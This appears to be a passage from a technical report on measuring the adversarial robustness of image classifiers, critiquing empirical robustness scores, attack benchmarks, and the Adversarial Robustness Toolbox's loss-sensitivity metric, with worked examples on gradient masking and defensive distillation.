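The apparent benefit of adversarial training depends on the attack. On the ordinary ImageNet network, DeepFool's median distance is more than three times SuperDeepFool's, but on the adversarially trained one it is only 1.7 times as large. Adversarial training multiplies the median distance by 4.4 when measured with DeepFool and by about 9 when measured with SuperDeepFool. The weaker attack understates the benefit of training here but exaggerated it in the earlier experiment, so there is no standard correction for scores from weak attacks.

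Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The same authors tested an ordinary MNIST network and one trained with interval bound propagation, a defence that limits how far the outputs can move when the input changes. ALMA's median ℓ2 perturbation was 1.34 on the ordinary network and 1.26 on the defended one, so the defence appears not to have improved ℓ2 robustness. FAB's medians were 1.36 and 3.34, which would make the defended network about two and a half times as robust. FAB used 10,000 gradient computations per image, ten times as many as ALMA, and succeeded on 99.98% of the images, so neither figure would have revealed that its estimate for the defended network was too high.

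Weak attacks can also distort conclusions about how network design affects robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch. With pooling, DeepFool's median more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90, while the median for SuperDeepFool, a stronger attack, rose by about 30%, from 0.16 to 0.21.

### Measuring the attacks themselves

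All of those figures come from the developers of SuperDeepFool. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object that people who propose a new attack usually design the experiment that shows it beating earlier ones. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

For every image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found. They then plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, once for this best combination and once for each attack alone. An attack that needs larger perturbations leaves more area under its curve. Its score, called optimality, is

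$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best combination leaves no correct answers, and each $A$ is the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose $\rho_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are both 1, the best combination leaves an area of 0.4, and an attack leaves 0.7. Its optimality is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

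In ℓ2, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD both reached 92.9%, and FMN reached 90.8%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so the team ran it at a series of budgets to find the smallest one that worked. DeepFool reached 40.6% in the version from Foolbox, another attack library, and 32.3% in the version from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which was lower than even the single-step gradient method's 37.9%.

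The pass limit may explain some of ART's poor result. Its DeepFool used all 2,000 passes on three of the five networks, and on the undefended network it changed only 78% of the predictions. But Foolbox's version needed about 160 passes on that network, succeeded on every image and scored higher. An empirical robustness score therefore depends on the software as well as the attack. A more extreme case is APGD in ℓ1, where the original code reached 90.9% and ART's version about 26%, mainly because ART restarts the attack from five random points by default and uses up the passes before it can try smaller budgets.

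One of the five networks uses a defence that causes gradient masking. Three implementations of DeepFool changed this network's predictions on 92% to 100% of the images, but their optimality was about 1%, meaning that their perturbations were far larger than necessary on nearly every image. Empirical robustness computed with any of these implementations would therefore be greatly inflated, despite the high success rate.

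No single attack reached 100% optimality in any norm, so it makes sense to combine several and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations give the best results for a fixed amount of computation. They chose them on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The margins in ℓ∞ were tiny because AutoAttack already scored above 98% on all 13.

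Optimality compares an attack only with the others in the pool. A score of 100% would mean that none of the others found a smaller perturbation for any image, but a smaller one may still exist.

### Averaging over successes

ART's formula averages only over inputs whose prediction changed, so the score can mislead even when the attack always finds the minimal perturbation. Suppose such an attack is limited to perturbations with a relative size of at most 0.05. On model A it changes 5 of 100 predictions, each with a perturbation of 0.01. On model B it changes all 100, each with a perturbation of 0.02. The formula gives A a score of 0.01 and B a score of 0.02, so B looks twice as robust even though the attack changed all of its predictions and only 5% of A's.

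The attack in this example is perfect, so each of the 95 inputs missing from A's score must be more than 0.05 from a change of class. A's true average is therefore above (5 × 0.01 + 95 × 0.05)/100 = 0.048, more than twice B's.

Making a model more robust can lower its score in the same way. Suppose half of a model's inputs change class at 0.01 and the other half at 0.04, for a score of 0.025. Further training moves the second half to 0.06, beyond the attack's limit, and leaves the first half unchanged. The score falls to 0.01 because it averages only the inputs on which the attack succeeds.

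Counting each failure as 0.05 would give A a sensible 0.048. But this works only because the attack is perfect. A real attack may fail on an input with an adversarial example at 0.02, and 0.05 would then be too high. The limit may also be hard to notice, since it can come from a maximum ε, a maximum number of steps or a bug in the code. (Detection time has a similar problem with attacks that never trigger an alarm.)

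### Success rates, medians and curves

The simplest remedy is to report the success rate next to the score. For models A and B, "0.01, with 5% success" and "0.02, with 100% success" would not mislead readers. The report should also define what counts as a success. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and computed no gradients, yet had a success rate of 5.2% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Those successes were almost certainly images that the network misclassified even without an attack.

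Another option is to take the median over all attacked inputs, counting each failure as an infinite distance. Model B's median is 0.02 and model A's is above 0.05, which ranks them more sensibly. The median is finite whenever the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs, and a few very large perturbations barely affect it. A median over successes alone would have the same bias as ART's mean.

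The most informative remedy is to report the whole curve of robust accuracy against the budget ε. A minimum-norm attack provides this curve in one run, because its perturbation sizes give the robust accuracy at every ε. If models A and B classify every input correctly before the attack, both curves start at 100%. A's drops to 95% at 0.01 and stays there up to 0.05, the attack's limit, beyond which there is no data. B's stays at 100% until 0.02 and then drops to zero. B is therefore safer against an attacker limited to 0.015, a difference that neither the success rate nor the median shows.

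Testing at a single perturbation budget can hide a difference between two models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with and without pooling. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, both versions had a robust accuracy of 0%. At 2/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.2% with pooling and 1.1% without.

Rankings also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. Twelve of the CIFAR-10 defences had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 ranking tests them under a norm they were not trained for. In ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models whose robustness curves crossed beyond the usual budget, so most of the reordering must happen at smaller budgets.

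To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose dividing the area under each model's robust-accuracy curve by the area for a hypothetical model whose distance on each image is the largest found for any model in the pool. This score again depends on an average, because the area under a model's curve equals its mean distance over all images, if images it misclassifies from the start count as zero. For model B, the area and the mean are both 100% × 0.02. Unlike ART's score, this mean includes all the inputs and takes accuracy into account, but it has the other weaknesses of a mean.

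### Norms and comparisons between datasets

The sign method is designed for ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 scores in the table at the start of this section put it at a disadvantage. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, the sign method's scores were 1.9 to 3 times DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in ℓ2. The norm also affected comparisons between models. On CIFAR-10, LeNet's DeepFool score was 1.3 times that of Network in Network in ℓ2 and 1.9 times in ℓ∞.

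A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still be weak against large changes to a few pixels, which ℓ1 and ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels) measure better. Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks don't cover such sparse changes. None of these norms measures how visible a change is. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows a picture of a horse that is still easy to recognise after a comparatively large perturbation (ℓ2 length 1.2). It concludes that the direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size.

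Scores are even harder to compare between datasets. DeepFool's score is 0.20 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.0027 for CaffeNet on ImageNet, but most of this 74-fold difference may come from dividing the perturbation's length by the image's length. When pixels range from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9 because it is mostly blank. A photograph with a typical pixel value of 0.5 has a length of about 28 at CIFAR-10's size (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and about 194 at a common ImageNet size (224 by 224). A perturbation of length 0.5 therefore has a relative size of 0.056 on MNIST, 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 on ImageNet.

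At these lengths, the DeepFool scores of LeNet on MNIST, LeNet on CIFAR-10 and CaffeNet correspond to distances of roughly 1.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The 74-fold difference in scores becomes a difference of about 3.5-fold in distance.

Absolute ℓ2 distance isn't a neutral measure either, because a larger image spreads the same length over more pixels. A perturbation of length 0.5 has a root-mean-square change per colour value of about 2.3 steps on the 0–255 scale at CIFAR-10's image size, but only a third of a step at ImageNet's. Rounding to whole steps when saving the ImageNet image as an 8-bit file could erase much of the perturbation.

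The usual budgets reflect the same difficulty. The ℓ2 budget for ImageNet is 3.0, six times that for CIFAR-10, but the ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10. Which dataset has the stronger attacker therefore depends on the norm. The safest use of empirical robustness is to compare models on the same images, with the same preprocessing, norm and attack, and to report the absolute distances along with the relative score.

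### What a mean can hide

Even with a perfect attack and no failures, a mean gives little information about the most fragile inputs. Suppose each of 1,000 images needs a perturbation of size 0.98 to change class under model C. Under model D, 990 of the images need a perturbation of size 1 and the other ten need one of size 0.001. Model D has the higher mean, 0.99, and the higher median, 1, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter needs a perturbation about a thousand times smaller against D than against C.

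The robust-accuracy curve shows this only as a drop from 100% to 99% at its left edge, which is easy to miss. Also reporting a low percentile, such as the distance within which the most fragile 1% of inputs change class, makes it clearer. This requires enough test images. If 1% of inputs are fragile, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 almost always contains some.

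## Local loss sensitivity: definition and calculation

An empirical robustness score always depends on the attack behind it. Local loss sensitivity removes that dependence by measuring how steep the loss is at the unaltered inputs, so nobody has to run an attack. For $n$ inputs with their true labels, Nicolae and colleagues define it as the average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient:

$$\text{loss sensitivity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)\big\|_2$$

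The calculation has four steps.

1. Run the network forward on an image and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Run backpropagation with the weights fixed, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Square these rates, add them up and take the square root.
4. Repeat for every image and average the results.

Calculating local loss sensitivity takes one forward and one backward pass per image, while DeepFool needs a thousand gradients for each step on an ImageNet network. The function in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) takes a trained model, a set of inputs and their labels, and returns a single number. It has no attack settings, but it needs the model's loss gradients, so it can't score a model that the user can only query.

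A lower score means a smoother model, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from empirical robustness. The score also depends on the input's units. Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255, and adapting the network so that its outputs stay the same, shrinks every input gradient, and therefore the score, by a factor of 255. Empirical robustness avoids this problem by dividing by the norm of the input.

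Loss sensitivity also depends on which images are used to measure it. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) noticed a "striking discrepancy" between gradient norms on training images and on test images. They suggest that what a network learns about keeping its gradients small doesn't generalize well to new data. A score computed on the training set may therefore be a poor estimate of the model's sensitivity in use.

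### What the toolbox describes and what it computes

Nicolae and colleagues introduce the score as an estimate of the model's Lipschitz constant, based on the gradients of the logits, but the formula matches neither part of that description.

The Lipschitz constant of the loss is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$|\mathcal{L}(x,y)-\mathcal{L}(x',y)|\le K\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. It is a ceiling on the steepness of the loss everywhere, while the score is an average of the steepness at $n$ points. If the gradient norm is 0.1 on 99 images and 10 on one, the score is about 0.2, but $K$ is at least 10 and could be higher still, because the loss may be steeper somewhere between the images.

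The gap between average and worst case also appears in real networks. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) compared an undefended network with one whose training penalised both average-case and worst-case steepness. The penalised network's average-case steepness was lower by a factor of 3.3 and its worst-case steepness by a factor of 9. Its median distance to an adversarial example was 5 times as large.

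As for the logits, the cross-entropy loss does depend on them, and the chain rule gives the connection:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\sum_{k\neq y}F_k(x)\,\big(\nabla Z_k(x)-\nabla Z_y(x)\big)$$

Each difference in brackets is the slope of the gap between a rival class and the true class, which is the same slope that DeepFool uses when the network classifies the image correctly. The loss gradient weights each slope by the probability the network assigns to that rival. For the handwritten 3, the weight is 0.11 for "8" and about 0.014 for each of the other eight digits. A network can therefore have steep logits and a small loss gradient at the same image if it is confident in the true class. The phrase "gradients of the prediction" in the current ART documentation could mean either the logit slopes or the loss gradient, but the formula shows which one a user gets.

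### Where the name comes from

ART cites *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), as the source of the score. They studied whether networks learn patterns in their training data or simply memorise each example, and used "loss-sensitivity" as a proxy for memorisation.

The idea is that a training example leaves a trace in the network. Training on an example $x$ changes the weights, the changed weights affect every later update, and so the loss many steps later still depends on what $x$ looked like. Arpit and colleagues measure this dependence with the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_t$, the average loss after $t$ training steps, with respect to the earlier example:

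$$g^t_x=\left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_t}{\partial x}\right\|_1,\qquad \bar g_x=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g^t_x$$

The average over $T$ steps, $\bar g_x$, is the loss-sensitivity of that example. It is computed by treating the whole sequence of training steps as one long calculation and running backpropagation through all of it.

A model with a single weight shows how Arpit and colleagues' measure differs from the ART score. The model predicts $w\cdot x$, its loss is half the squared error, its weight starts at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1. One training step on the example $x=2$, whose correct output is 2, moves the weight to $0.2x=0.4$. On a new example, $x'=1$ with correct output 1, the loss is now ½(0.4 − 1)² = 0.18. Arpit and colleagues measure how this loss would have changed if the training example had been slightly different. Since $w=0.2x$, the derivative with respect to $x$ is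 (0.4 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.12, a sensitivity of 0.12. The ART score is more relevant to an attacker who alters inputs to a finished model. It keeps the weight at 0.4 and changes the new example, so the derivative with respect to $x'$ is (0.4 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.24, a sensitivity of 0.24.

Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two layers of 16 units on 1,000 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on random data, which it can fit only by memorising. Virtually all the random examples had a high loss-sensitivity, but only some of the real digits did. They tracked how unevenly loss-sensitivity was spread across examples with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when a few examples account for nearly all of the total. It was higher for the real digits.

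The difference remained when each of the 1,000 examples had its own class. The authors also split the loss by class. An example mostly affected the loss for its own class, but with real digits the effect spread further into other classes, which they interpreted as a sign that several digits share patterns. The results were similar with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

From this, Arpit and colleagues conclude that the measure responds to memorisation and that networks probably don't memorise real data, at least not in the way they memorise noise. The network was tiny, and they had no independent measure of memorisation to check loss sensitivity against. More importantly for this report, the experiment involved no attacks, so it provides no evidence that loss sensitivity tracks robustness.

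| | Arpit and colleagues | Nicolae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss after $t$ training steps | Loss on one input, finished model |
| Gradient with respect to | An earlier training example | That same input |
| Weights | Change with the example | Fixed |
| Norm | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
| Average over | Training steps | Test inputs |
| Result | One value per example | One value per model |
| Purpose | Estimate memorisation | Estimate smoothness |

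The same paper also uses the critical sample ratio, which is the share of data points that have an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ distance. This is closer to what an ART user wants than loss sensitivity is. Arpit and colleagues used it to judge how complicated a network's decision regions are, and they had to run an attack to estimate it.

### Input gradients and memorisation since then

Later work on memorisation uses a gradient much more like ART's. The standard memorisation score, as given in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), is the probability that a model classifies a training example correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it does so after training without that example. If the probabilities are 95% and 40%, the score is 0.55. A high score means the model gets the example right mainly because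 it has seen it. Computing the score exactly requires retraining the model for every example left out.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes an estimate that needs less computation. It takes the gradient of the loss on each training example with respect to that example and adds it up over training. The reasoning is that a network learns typical examples early and memorised ones late, so the loss on a memorised example stays steep for longer. Training already involves a backward pass, so the method adds negligible computation. The paper reports that, because training can also stop early, the method needs up to five orders of magnitude less computation than the full memorisation score. It is also about ten times as fast as the proxy in the group's earlier paper, *Towards Memorization Estimation* (2025), which adds up the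 loss instead of the gradient.

The gain in speed reduces accuracy. According to Papernotes' third-party summary of *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, accumulated gradients correlate with the memorisation score at 0.72 on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on ImageNet, compared with 0.79 and 0.64 for accumulated loss. In the same summary, the quantity is a sum of squared ℓ2 norms, so each term is the square of what ART would compute for that example at that moment in training. The input gradient at a training image therefore reflects both how well the network has learned that image and how vulnerable the network is to attack, which is another reason to compute the ART score on test images.

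### Why the gradient bears on attacks

The case for using the score as a measure of vulnerability rests on a short derivation. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y)\approx\mathcal{L}(x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)$$

An attacker with budget ε in the ℓp norm wants to make the last term as large as possible. We write $g$ for the gradient. The best perturbation depends on the norm.

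- In ℓ2, the attacker should move straight along $g$. A step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
- In ℓ∞, the best perturbation is the step of the fast gradient sign method, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.
- In ℓ1, the pixels share one total, so the attacker should spend all of it on the pixel with the largest entry. The loss rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$.

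The general rule is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot g=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) contains a proof in a few lines, since the dual norm is by definition the largest value of $v\cdot g$ over all $v$ with $\|v\|_p\le 1$. (The rule ignores the limits on pixel values.)

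Local loss sensitivity times ε is the first-order estimate of how much the best ℓ2 attack with budget ε raises the loss, averaged over images. If the score is 0.6 and the budget is 0.1, the estimate is 0.06. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the estimate is exact only for infinitely small perturbations and that higher-order terms may dominate at a real budget, although their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually matters most.

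### Matching the norm to the attack

An ℓ2 score is right for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, which are more common in published tests, the right score is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) makes the same point about comparing the vulnerability of images. ART's function has no setting for the norm, so users who need the ℓ1 version must compute it separately, by adding up the absolute values of the rates in step 3 instead of their squares.

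The choice of norm can change which of two models appears more sensitive. Suppose that, on a typical MNIST image, model A's gradient has an entry of 1 at one pixel and 0 everywhere else, while model B's has an entry of 0.03 at all 784 pixels. The ℓ2 norms are 1 for A and 0.84 for B, so ART ranks B as the smoother model. But the ℓ1 norms are 1 and 23.5, so to first order, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 raises A's loss by 0.1 and B's by 2.35. The ℓ1 norm of a gradient with 784 entries can be anything from 1 to 28 times its ℓ2 norm, depending on how evenly its magnitude is spread across the entries.

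Image size causes a similar problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start with a single neuron connected to $d$ pixels. Standard initialization gives each weight a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the ℓ2 norm of the gradient stays about the same for any image size, while the ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies $d$ by 49 and the ℓ1 norm by about 7, but the ℓ2 norm barely changes.

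The ℓ1 norm provably grows with image size for a wide class of untrained networks. In experiments, this growth persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. An ℓ2 score can therefore miss an increase in vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks as images get larger. It can also miss an increase in vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks, because evaluators normally allow larger ℓ2 budgets on larger images.

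### A logistic example

A linear model with two classes makes it possible to compare the gradient with the true distance. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ be the score of the true class against the other, positive when the model is right, and let $\|w\|_2=5$. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}=\log(1+e^{-f}),\qquad \|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_2=\sigma(-f)\,\|w\|_2,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

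Here σ(−f) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. At an input with $f=2$, that probability is 0.119, so the gradient norm is 0.119 × 5, or about 0.60. The input is 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary.

The loss sensitivity of 0.60 predicts the increase in loss accurately for small steps towards the boundary, but underestimates it for larger ones. The loss starts at 0.127. A step of 0.01 raises it by 0.0061, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.0060. A step of 0.1 raises it by 0.074, compared with an estimate of 0.060. At the boundary, 0.4 away, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, but the estimate is only 0.365. The loss gets steeper as the model becomes less confident, and the gradient at the starting point does not measure this change.

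*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives the second-order term that the estimate omits. Adding it here raises the prediction at the boundary to 0.575, which is better but still too low. A deep network adds curvature of its own. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), two models with similar gradient norms at the original images had quite different norms a short distance away.

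The same example shows why it matters that the score is not a Lipschitz constant. Suppose someone uses the steepness of the loss to estimate how far the input must move for the loss to reach log 2. The gradient at the input gives (0.693 − 0.127)/0.60, or about 0.95, more than twice the true distance of 0.4. The Lipschitz constant of this loss is 5, the value that the gradient norm approaches when the model is badly wrong. Dividing by 5 instead gives 0.11, which is far below 0.4 but is a valid lower bound, since the loss can't rise faster than 5 per unit anywhere. Dividing $f$ by its own slope gives exactly 0.4, so for this model the logit gradient that Nicolae and colleagues mention would have been more useful than the loss gradient in their formula.

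### Which images drive the average

The table adds three more inputs to the same model.

| $f$ | Gradient norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (misclassified) | 3.66 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Among the correctly classified inputs, a larger gradient means a closer boundary, but the gradient isn't inversely proportional to the distance. Between $f=2$ and $f=5$, the distance grows by a factor of 2.5 while the gradient shrinks by a factor of 18. The loss sensitivity over the four inputs is 1.54, and the misclassified input accounts for 59% of it. A model's score can therefore rise because it makes more mistakes or is less confident, even if its decision boundary hasn't moved closer to the images. Also reporting the average over the correctly classified inputs alone would show how much of the score comes from mistakes.

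This may help to explain a puzzling result in *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022), which used ART to score models that identify individual devices. Adversarial training raised loss sensitivity from 5.14 to 6.84, which indicates a less smooth model, but it also raised empirical robustness from 0.0616 to 0.0648, which indicates a slightly more robust one. Lower confidence on ordinary inputs could produce this combination, but so could the choice of attack. The empirical robustness figures come from the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.05, and a 5% difference under that attack is weak evidence that robustness changed.

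Some newer gradient scores do without the true label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, compute the input gradient for every possible label and combine them, weighted by the model's own probabilities, into a matrix:

$$M(x)=\sum_{k}F_k(x)\,\nabla_x\log F_k(x)\,\nabla_x\log F_k(x)^{\!\top}$$

For a small perturbation $\delta$, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}M(x)\,\delta$ approximates how much the model's output probabilities change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The largest eigenvalue of $M(x)$ corresponds to the worst direction for an ℓ2 perturbation of a given length, and Zhang and colleagues average that eigenvalue over a dataset. For each image, this takes one gradient per class instead of a single gradient.

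In the logistic example, the eigenvalue is σ(f)σ(−f)‖w‖², which is 2.62 at both $f=2$ and $f=-2$. Both inputs are 0.4 from the boundary, but their loss sensitivities are 0.60 and 4.40, respectively. The newer score thus keeps misclassified inputs from dominating the average. It still shrinks towards zero as the model grows more confident, as loss sensitivity does on correctly classified inputs.

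## Why a small gradient does not show that a model is robust

An attacker only has to find a nearby image that the model gets wrong, and such an image can exist even if the loss isn't steep at the original image. A model whose loss is nearly flat at every test image has a low loss sensitivity, but it can still have adversarial examples close to all of those images. This can happen because the model is very confident, because the loss surface is curved, or because some component of the model makes the gradient unreliable.

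### Multiplying the logits

In the logistic example of the previous section, one input had a margin of $f=2$ and a slope of $\|w\|_2=5$, so the boundary was 0.4 away. Suppose someone multiplies the model's logits by a constant $c$. The margin and its slope both grow by a factor of $c$, so the distance to the boundary, which is their ratio, stays the same. No prediction changes for any input. The norm of the loss gradient, however, becomes

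$$c\,\|w\|_2\,\sigma(-cf).$$

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Slope of the margin | Loss gradient norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 0.0000001 | 0.4 |

At $c=10$ the slope is ten times as steep, but the norm is lower because the probability of the wrong class falls from 0.12 to about two billionths. At $c=0.1$ the probability of the wrong class is 0.45, but the norm is low because the slope is gentle. The norm peaks at about 0.70, near $c=0.64$. A model can therefore look smoother by becoming either more or less confident.

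For misclassified inputs, the gradient grows instead. In the same example, the gradient norm at the input with $f=-1$ rises from 3.66 to 50 at $c=10$. The score over all four inputs rises from 1.54 to 12.6, while the average over the three correctly classified inputs falls from 0.84 to 0.11. The model has the same boundary and makes the same mistakes in both cases.

Ordinary training can produce such differences. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network trained for longer may simply have larger logits.

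### Defensive distillation

The best-known example in real networks is the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). It changes the softmax to divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature. The defence has four steps.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as $T=100$.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
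3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at $T=1$.

Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the gradients that an attacker would use on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This average was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 images after distillation at $T=100$. They concluded that the distilled network was smoother around the data and that fooling it would require larger perturbations. The success rate of their attack on MNIST fell from 95.89% to 0.45% after distillation, which seemed to confirm this conclusion.

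They also computed a version of empirical robustness, the average share of pixels that the attack had to change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at $T=20$. The attack could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels (14.3%), so the 13.79% probably reflects this limit more than the network's robustness. The gradient score and the attack score agreed because the attack relied on the gradients that had vanished.

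*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the effect to the size of the logits. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division stops at test time. The average ℓ1 norm of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. With logits of that size, the probabilities of the wrong classes and the gradients are often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero.

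Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, their attack produced the class they wanted on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against a network without the defence, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

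Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), tested distilled networks with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which works directly on the logits and succeeded every time. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance was 2.2 for a distilled network and 1.76 for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. These increases are real, and the one on CIFAR-10 is larger than the paper's phrase "almost no value" suggests. But they are tiny compared with the fall in the gradient, which shrank by a factor of more than $10^{30}$. On MNIST, the correlation between the training temperature and the distance was −0.05.

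The scale of the logits does not fully explain why attacks fail on distilled networks, because the fast gradient sign method still failed after the logits had been divided by $T$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* offers no explanation for this. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which studies training that penalises large input gradients, found that distillation protects against certain attacks differently from such a penalty and can leave a model more vulnerable than an undefended one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised version of the defence, accepts that attackers can evade the original.

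### Curvature

Using logits instead of the loss removes the effect of scale, but the gradient still describes only one point. Suppose the margin along some direction is

$$g(x)=1-25x^2$$

and the image is at $x=0$. The slope there is zero, so the loss gradient is zero too, and dividing the margin by its slope would put the boundary infinitely far away. The margin actually reaches zero at $x=0.2$. Halfway there, the loss gradient is already 1.60. A linear model with a margin of 1 and a slope of 1 has a loss gradient of 0.27 at its starting point, and therefore scores as less smooth, although its boundary is five times as far away.

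Curvature can also make a robust model look vulnerable. The margin $1-0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of −10 at $x=0$, so a linear estimate puts the decision boundary 0.1 away, but the margin never falls below 0.99.

Arpit and colleagues added random noise to their search for adversarial examples near their data, so that the search could move off a point where the gradient is zero. Noise also works against defences that flatten the loss only in a small region around each data point. According to *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an attacker can escape that region by adding a little noise to the image. In the example above, noise that moves the input from 0 to 0.1 is enough to reveal a steep loss.

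### Components that spoil the gradient

Goodfellow's account of gradient masking includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and they describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

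- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. They arise when the model contains a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values, or when the arithmetic is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the model randomises its input or its own computation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes it behave like an extremely deep network.

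Rounding the input drives the loss sensitivity score to zero, but randomness usually raises it. Suppose the true gradient on an MNIST image has a norm of 0.60, and random components in the model add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the gradient's 784 entries. The noise has a norm of about 1.4, which raises the measured norm to about 1.52. The model then seems less smooth than it is, yet it is harder to attack by gradient because the direction the attacker gets is mostly noise. Averaging the gradient over 100 runs reduces the noise to 0.14 and the measured norm to 0.62.

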